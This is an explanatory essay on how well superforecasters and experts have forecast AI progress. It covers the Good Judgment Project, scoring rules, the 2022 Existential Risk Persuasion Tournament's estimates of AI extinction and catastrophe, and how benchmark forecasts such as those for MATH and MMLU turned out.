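# How well forecasters have predicted AI progress, and whether superforecasters' views on AI catastrophe should change the public's

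## Superforecasters, AI-focused forecasters and how forecasts are scored

Since 2022, several research groups have asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters for numerical forecasts about AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of out-predicting thousands of other people in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The questions range from what score the best AI system will get on a certain mathematics test by next summer to whether AI will have killed everyone by 2100.

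Superforecasters have the best general record of any group in these studies, and they are the least worried about AI extinction. In a 2022 tournament, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at about a sixth of the experts' figure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI. But on the tournament's short-range questions, the superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems) by more than the experts did. Someone choosing which group's estimate to adopt could therefore cite track records in favor of either, so it matters what kinds of questions the superforecasters' record covers.

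### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. By 2005, when he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The book showed that specialists struggled to outdo experts from other fields and often had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from how often such events had happened before (as restated in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Most readers took away the joke that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps", as Harford (2026) still puts it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, but Tetlock rejects that reading.

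In 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, set five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, the team that won every year. Over four years, it gathered more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 questions (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

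The project chose its superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. The top 2% of forecasters earned the title, and in the second year the organisers put them into five elite teams of 12. Some experts the project consulted predicted that this would fail, because in a field of thousands a few people will finish near the top by luck and then fall back toward the average. The superforecasters did not fall back, and their averaged forecasts in the second year beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. Part of their success may have come from having a flattering label and strong teammates rather than from their own ability. Tetlock and colleagues say they had not yet tested how ordinary forecasters would do with the same label. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since found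 new superforecasters through a public website, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette.

IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between early October and the end of November 2011, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) count 199 such questions in the first two years, open for 109 days on average and never for more than 418. The superforecasters therefore earned their reputation on political and economic questions that would be settled within about a year, many of them about events with plenty of precedent.

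### The comparison with analysts and experts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. A *Washington Post* columnist reported a version of it in November 2013. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (March 2022), the research consultancy Arb's review of every study its staff could find on the subject, found only weak support for the claim.

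The evidence usually cited for this claim is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so that the price served as a probability. Over 139 questions, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But that method pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good past scores, and then pushed the combined forecast toward 0 or 1. The analysts' market prices were not adjusted in these ways, and their market seems to have had few trades. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in a market of their own, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

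Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, later put the like-for-like advantage at about 10%, too small to be statistically significant, in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Their indirect argument is that, a year after the Goldstein comparison, a market of only superforecasters matched the pooled method that had beaten the analysts. That is some evidence, though it combines results from different years and different questions.

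Intelligence analysts are also a poor stand-in for experts because, as Christian Ruhl pointed out in reply to Arb, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. There is very little evidence comparing forecasters with experts on questions in the experts' own field. One project tracked both groups across 217 questions about infectious disease. The experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best.

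Superforecasters clearly predict better than the general public, but only slightly better than experts where the two have been compared. Arb also guessed, with 40% confidence, that machine learning might be a field where expertise helps considerably, and suggested recruiting machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. Arb published that guess before the 2022 AI tournament began.

### Who counts as what

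In these studies, a domain expert is someone the organisers chose for professional knowledge of the subject, such as a machine-learning researcher or an economist who works on technology. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) distinguishes this expertise from forecasting skill. Organisers can identify experts from their résumés, but they can identify skilled forecasters only where forecasts are scored. An AI-focused forecaster forecasts AI in particular and follows it closely, and may or may not have a technical job or a record of forecasting other subjects.

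These groups overlap. An engineer at an AI company who enters forecasting contests for fun could appear as an expert in one study and an AI-focused forecaster in the next. Yagudin reviews the forecasting literature and also co-leads a forecasting group, Samotsvety. Ezra Karger has been a superforecaster and is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded and which is behind most of the studies in this field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes FRI's current panel as including superforecasters, AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. A superforecaster who has spent two years reading AI papers is still counted as a superforecaster, so a gap between two groups' medians partly reflects how the organisers assigned people to groups.

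### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two people forecast the same event, one giving it a 10% chance and the other 30%, and the event happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster gets (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second gets (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred, about 2.30 for the first and 1.20 for the second.

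| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's real chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the event's unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

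The logarithmic rule penalizes confident dismissals that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier rule does. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The choice of rule therefore affects any comparison between groups that disagree about very small probabilities.

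Published Brier scores also come in two versions. One counts only the squared error on "it will happen". Mellers and colleagues add the squared error on "it won't", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Their scale runs from 0 to 2. Spreading probability evenly over all the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the project's volunteers averaged 0.30.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. But a well-calibrated forecaster isn't always useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. That also takes discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The Brier score reflects both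 calibration and discrimination.

Harford illustrates the size of the superforecasters' lead with figures from ForecastBench, an FRI project that compares human and AI forecasters. Its index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering "50%" to every question. Superforecasters score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, so the lead is real, but superforecasters are still far from certainty. Someone would score 68.9 by saying 68.9% about a list of events that all then occurred. In simple Brier scores, where lower is better, superforecasters get about 0.10 and ordinary people about 0.14. The best specialised AI forecasting systems had reached 68.8 on the index by the autumn of 2026, though the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

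### How many questions it takes

In the example above, the forecaster who said 30% scored better, but that is weak evidence that they knew more. If the real chance was 10%, the forecaster who said 10% was exactly right and still scored worse, which would happen one time in ten.

Scoring forecasters on more questions reduces the role of luck, but slowly. Suppose the same two people keep forecasting 10% and 30% for a series of unrelated events, each with a real chance of 10%. The person saying 30% gets the better overall score only if more than a fifth of the events happen. The chance of that is still about 7% over ten questions, and about 1% over fifty. Closer forecasts take many more questions to tell apart. If the less accurate forecaster had said 15% instead of 30%, it would take nearly 600 questions for the average gap in their Brier scores to reach two standard errors, the usual rough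 threshold for ruling out luck.

This is why Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers to start with thousands of forecasters and 100 or more questions if they have the means. Differences between large groups show up sooner, and they reflect real, lasting skill at this sort of forecasting. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

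The arithmetic holds only for unrelated questions, and questions about AI are usually related. If progress speeds up in general, scores on a dozen benchmarks will rise together, and a forecaster who expected slower progress will miss all twelve for the same reason. Those misses are weaker evidence about the forecaster's judgment than twelve misses on separate topics such as Greek debt and North Korea, but they are still good evidence about the forecaster's view of AI progress.

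### A forecast for 2100

Scoring would do little to show whether 0.4% or 4% is the better forecast of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The result would come too late to help anyone deciding what to do about AI in the 2020s. Even then, if humanity survives, that would favour the lower forecast by odds of only about 1.04 to 1, because the two forecasts gave survival chances of 99.6% and 96%. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Organisers can instead reward forecasters for coming close to their peers' consensus, which Atanasov and Himmelstein list among the substitutes for late-resolving questions, but that measures agreement rather than accuracy.

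There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are even a couple of decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons over 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he could score the answers. The specialists had beaten the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster for borders as the forecasts reached further ahead, and expertise had not helped there even at short range. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. The generalists were also not superforecasters, a group that did not yet exist. It is unknown how quickly superforecasters' accuracy would decline over decades. An extrapolation in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* is compatible with it declining "fairly slowly",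 but the extrapolation is based on the Good Judgment Project's short-range questions.

Very small probabilities are especially hard to forecast. People tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk accumulates. A constant yearly risk *f* becomes 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* years, so 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a century. Similarly, a 0.4% risk by 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of a little over 1 in 20,000 per year, and no forecaster has had practice and feedback on judgments of that size. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and he thinks the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

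### Outside view, inside view and the kinds of disaster

When a forecast has no score, how the forecaster arrived at the number matters a good deal. In November 2011, forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had to predict whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. A forecaster taking the outside view would start from how often rulers facing an uprising have lost power within three months. One taking the inside view would look at Syria itself, such as whether army units were defecting and whether Assad's allies abroad were wavering. The project trained its volunteers to begin with the outside view, trying several comparison classes, and then adjust for the particulars of the case.

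Forecasters could compare Assad with many other rulers, but human extinction has no past frequency, so the starting probability depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison class. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gives a very low number. Comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species gives a much higher one, but choosing that comparison already requires an inside view of what AI will become.

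How much experts and superforecasters disagree also depends on which disaster a question describes. FRI's 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of living people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The death of nine people in ten would therefore count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. Karger notes that experts gave extinction from any cause about six times the probability that superforecasters did, but gave catastrophe only about twice the probability.

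Neither threshold captures loss of control, which usually means that people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down AI systems that are acting against their wishes. Loss of control could lead to extinction, or it could kill nobody, at least for a time. An AI catastrophe can also happen without it. For example, a terrorist might kill a tenth of humanity with a pathogen designed by an AI system that did exactly what its user asked. Someone can put the probability of extinction caused by AI well under 1% and the probability of loss of control many times higher without contradiction.

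## The 2022 tournament: what superforecasters and experts said about extinction

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war and other causes were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also spent months trying to persuade one another.

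When Tetlock and Karger applied for funding in 2021, people discussing these risks often quoted a table in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates. Others had also published estimates, but their definitions of AI risk ranged from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. FRI spent about six months writing definitions so that all participants would forecast the same events.

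### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap these numbers, including the one Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 were AI experts. Karger remembers about ten nuclear experts.

FRI looked for experts in universities, companies and think tanks, and through its staff's professional contacts. It also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, inviting readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning it consists of people who were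 available and willing to take part and doesn't represent AI experts in general.

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they produced more than five million words.

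All the participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction. FRI also gave each of them a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the most accurate forecasters on these questions. To reward persuasion, it also paid the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

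### Paying for forecasts about 2100

A bonus payable in 2100 wouldn't motivate participants, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' answers.

Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 1% and the typical expert to say 4%. The actual medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. FRI would score the predictions of 1% and 4% against those medians, and the participant's own 5% wouldn't affect the score.

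The method relies on the other group being careful forecasters. If such forecasters tend to end up near the truth, someone predicting their answer has a reason to work out the truth. Karger points out that the method would fail if people had to predict the answer of a random person in New York, because the best guess at that person's answer to a hard question might just be 50%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper setting out the plan for this kind of tournament, acknowledges that the gains might be modest and might not extend beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

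Karger and his coauthors had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500. They paid the first group nothing for accuracy, the second for being close to the truth, and the third for being close to the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. But the experiment used short-range questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for questions about 2100.

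In the XPT, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is at most a weak reason to trust the lower numbers, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

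A simpler explanation is that most people assume others think somewhat as they do. Someone whose own estimate is low will therefore tend to guess that the superforecasters' estimates were low too, and will score well because they were, whatever the real risk is. At the other end, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Short-range accuracy doesn't help to choose between the high and low estimates either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

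The numbers people usually quote from the tournament are the participants' own long-range forecasts. FRI did not pay for those directly.

### The estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI. The expert figures in the table come from specialists in each risk, except in the rows for any cause, where they come from experts in every field.

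| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | about 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

A figure of 3.9% for the AI experts' estimate of extinction has circulated in online discussions. The correct median is 3%, which is also the figure in *The Economist*'s report, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

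The two groups agreed almost exactly about the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural dangers, whose past frequency scientists can estimate. So the experts didn't simply give high probabilities to every unlikely disaster. Nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as superforecasters did. The ratio for AI was nearly the same, so whatever caused the disagreement wasn't specific to AI.

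Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed most, in relative terms, about the risk of AI causing extinction in the near future. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, 200 times higher. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio fell to 8. In percentage points, the gap grew from almost nothing for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100. Karger thinks either measure can be the right one, depending on its use. For 2100, a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies the probability by the harm will give answers eight times apart, while someone who only wants to know whether the risk exceeds 5% will get the same answer from both groups.

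Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They probably reasoned that a nuclear war would leave survivors on remote islands and in bunkers. Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that participants rated AI highest because it could hunt survivors down.

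Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be too hard for an AI system. They said that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and that people would fight back. Teams with higher estimates replied that there were many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might only need to succeed once. These arguments about the last survivors can explain only a small part of the disagreement, though. The AI experts' median was still more than five times the superforecasters' on the question about a tenth of humanity dying, which wouldn't require reaching people in remote places.

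Both groups put AI first when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among efforts to prevent these disasters. When it asked them to divide $50 billion assuming nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers. Hadshar suggests they thought AI risk was underfunded in 2022, even though they thought it deserved less in total than nuclear risk. So the superforecasters' forecast of well under 1% did not mean they thought AI risk was unimportant.

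### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

Superforecasters may have given low numbers because they doubted that very capable AI would exist in time to do much harm. FRI looked into this by surveying 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts after the tournament. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world about as much as that would.

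| Median | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, as forecast in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row differs from the medians in the earlier table because it includes only the people who answered the survey.

When they assumed AGI, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate and AI experts tripled theirs, so the timing of AGI mattered to both. But the experts' estimate was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. The main tournament also supports this. The superforecasters' median date for AI having a long list of advanced abilities was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, a fairly modest difference given how far apart they were on extinction.

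The superforecasters also seem to have doubted that impressive abilities would change the world quickly. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when it was defined in terms of replacing human labour, though they expected AI to have the list of advanced abilities by 2060. They put the chance of the world economy growing more than 15% in a single year before 2100 at 2% to 3%, while the AI experts put it at 25%. Karger regards this as one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament outside the questions on risk.

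In the survey, superforecasters estimated "the probability of human extinction" once AGI existed, but the question did not specify that AI had to be the cause. If they took it literally, their 1% is no higher than the 1% that superforecasters in the tournament gave to extinction from any cause without assuming AGI. Given the survey's purpose, they probably understood the question to be about AI, but the claim that their estimate quadrupled depends on that interpretation.

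### Four months of argument

The superforecasters and experts barely moved closer together, though FRI had hoped they would by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgment. At the start, when everyone forecast alone, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

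The experts' median had halved, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the superforecasters had also lowered their forecasts, moving away from the experts, whose median was still eight times theirs. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if the participants' forecasts were independent, and they weren't, because participants had been arguing in teams. He also thinks news during those months, such as growing attention to AI safety, may have reassured some experts.

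Dropouts make the change even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger believes the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, so he treats the dropouts as a serious problem for measuring persuasion but not for the final estimates. Anyone who disagrees can use the private forecasts from the start, when the groups were even further apart.

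Karger read the discussions as they happened. In one, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that Ord was just one philosopher with an opinion, and the discussion stalled. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalls in Astral Codex Ten that many of his colleagues thought recent progress was the latest round of hype. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. That person changed their mind on this point after learning of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, but probably had other similar doubts that the two never discussed.

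The format caused some of the failure. Participants had to argue in comment threads, and several told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that they would have preferred calls and smaller teams. One participant, who had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, often waited more than a week for a response and by then no longer remembered the details clearly. McCluskey thought 59 questions were far too many, and Karger now agrees that FRI should have asked fewer and structured the debates more. A biology expert wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that advances in synthetic biology had created some new ways to kill people, but that the tournament's policy against sharing dangerous information made it hard to convince the superforecasters.

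But better conditions might not have helped much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later had 22 people debate only AI, for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, and the two sides still hardly converged. FRI also followed up with a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their estimates.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after it passes a level of ability it was far from reaching in 2022.

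### Reasons for caution

#### Uneven effort

Some participants have harshly criticised the tournament's quality. One commented on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument, and that FRI seemed to have wrongly classed them as a superforecaster. Another did the private forecasts with care but lost interest and quit when nobody on the team started a discussion. McCluskey met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with the best criticisms of their view.

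Karger accepts that the exchanges varied in quality. He says some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand" while others were excellent, and that he saw good and bad engagement in every group. He also says that no earlier study had got as much work from experts and superforecasters on these subjects, and that critics can always say participants should have spent longer.

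Superforecasters' first answers on AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, but a few careless or eccentric answers at either end hardly move the median. A median doesn't protect against many people copying each other, though, and the same biology expert admits to going along with everyone else's predictions on AI. Copying like this wouldn't affect the AI experts' 3%, but it could affect the 6% for extinction from any cause, which includes answers from experts in every field.

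#### Who chose to take part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, so these experts may well have been more worried about AI than AI researchers as a whole.

Karger replies that the experts' estimates were in line with those from earlier surveys of experts, which is only mildly reassuring because those surveys also depended on who chose to answer. He adds that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would have lowered the expert median. Superforecasters also chose whether to take part, and three told Karger they wouldn't because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks.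 If others stayed away for the same reason, a full sample of superforecasters would have given an estimate even lower than 0.38%.

The nuclear estimates are some evidence that the experts weren't repeating what they had heard in the movement. Ord, whose book was influential there, gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or another permanent disaster) by 2120. The nuclear experts gave it about a 0.5% chance of causing extinction alone, by an earlier date.

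People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. They may reasonably believe that the world is fragile or that AI will make the other dangers worse, or they may just be pessimists. Karger says the data can't separate these explanations.

#### The wording of the questions

FRI separately surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' and experts' answers. FRI then showed the same people the probabilities of eight to ten other events, including very unlikely ones such as death by lightning, and asked again, this time for odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Both fell by a factor of more than half a million,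 although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. When FRI repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant "very unlikely" both times, first in percentages and then in odds. Examples can also push estimates up. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that he gave as correct.

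The main tournament also gave participants examples. The background notes for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. This could have drawn the experts toward 5%, though the superforecasters had the same notes and began at 0.5%.

Replying in a personal capacity to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, an FRI employee thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. The commenter agreed but said the effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the public's answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, it might still lower the superforecasters' by three, which would turn 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and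 Harris in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the alternative wording on superforecasters or experts.

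## How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

Soon after the XPT began, its participants received a warning about AI from the results of another forecasting contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had opened the contest in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's own group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, from problems in competitions for strong high-school students. When the contest opened, the best system got 6.9% of the problems right. The forecasters' combined estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

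The jump came from a single Google model, Minerva, whose result Google published on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing excuses them only a little, because they had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and they hadn't expected AI to pass 50% until about 2025. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was about 68%. They did better on the two visual benchmarks, where AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat more slowly at classifying pictures altered to fool it.

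Low effort and software limits may not fully explain these forecasters' poor results. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range of scores people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Yagudin co-leads, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, using software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, even with four more years. Eli Lifland, an AI-focused forecaster who had entered the Hypermind contest, wrote afterwards that his MATH forecast would probably have been poor even with a free choice of range.

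Forecasters might have done better if they had started from the history of other new benchmarks. One commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Such cases would have led them to leave more room for a large jump on MATH. They would have expected little change if they had started from MATH's own short history, since its creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew.

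Steinhardt doubted that his colleagues in machine learning would have done any better. He had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high when they came out, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most researchers. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

At least one XPT participant cited the contest in their written reasoning and added, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". But in their first forecasts, made around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt concludes that the superforecasters had missed the news about Minerva and that the AI experts may have heard it in time. The superforecasters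 raised their forecasts considerably by October.

### The four AI results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 XPT questions that had closed by mid-2025. The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably treating each target date as a separate question. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

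| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The tasks are quite different. MATH requires a system to work out answers without any options to choose from. Computer science undergraduates who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, many of them from practice papers for real exams, and random guessing would score about 25%. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages that are often thousands of words long. The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal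 standard in July 2025. In 2022 the experts had expected this to happen in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035.

For the first three rows, the percentages presumably refer to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would fall above its median forecast as often as below it. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. So both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, though the experts were less wrong.

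Forecasters don't always make this mistake. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, checked the forecasts from an AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The true values were spread evenly through the predicted ranges, and overall the forecasters expected neither too much progress nor too little. The tournament asked different questions from the XPT, so this doesn't show that Metaculus users would have beaten the XPT's experts on the four questions in the table.

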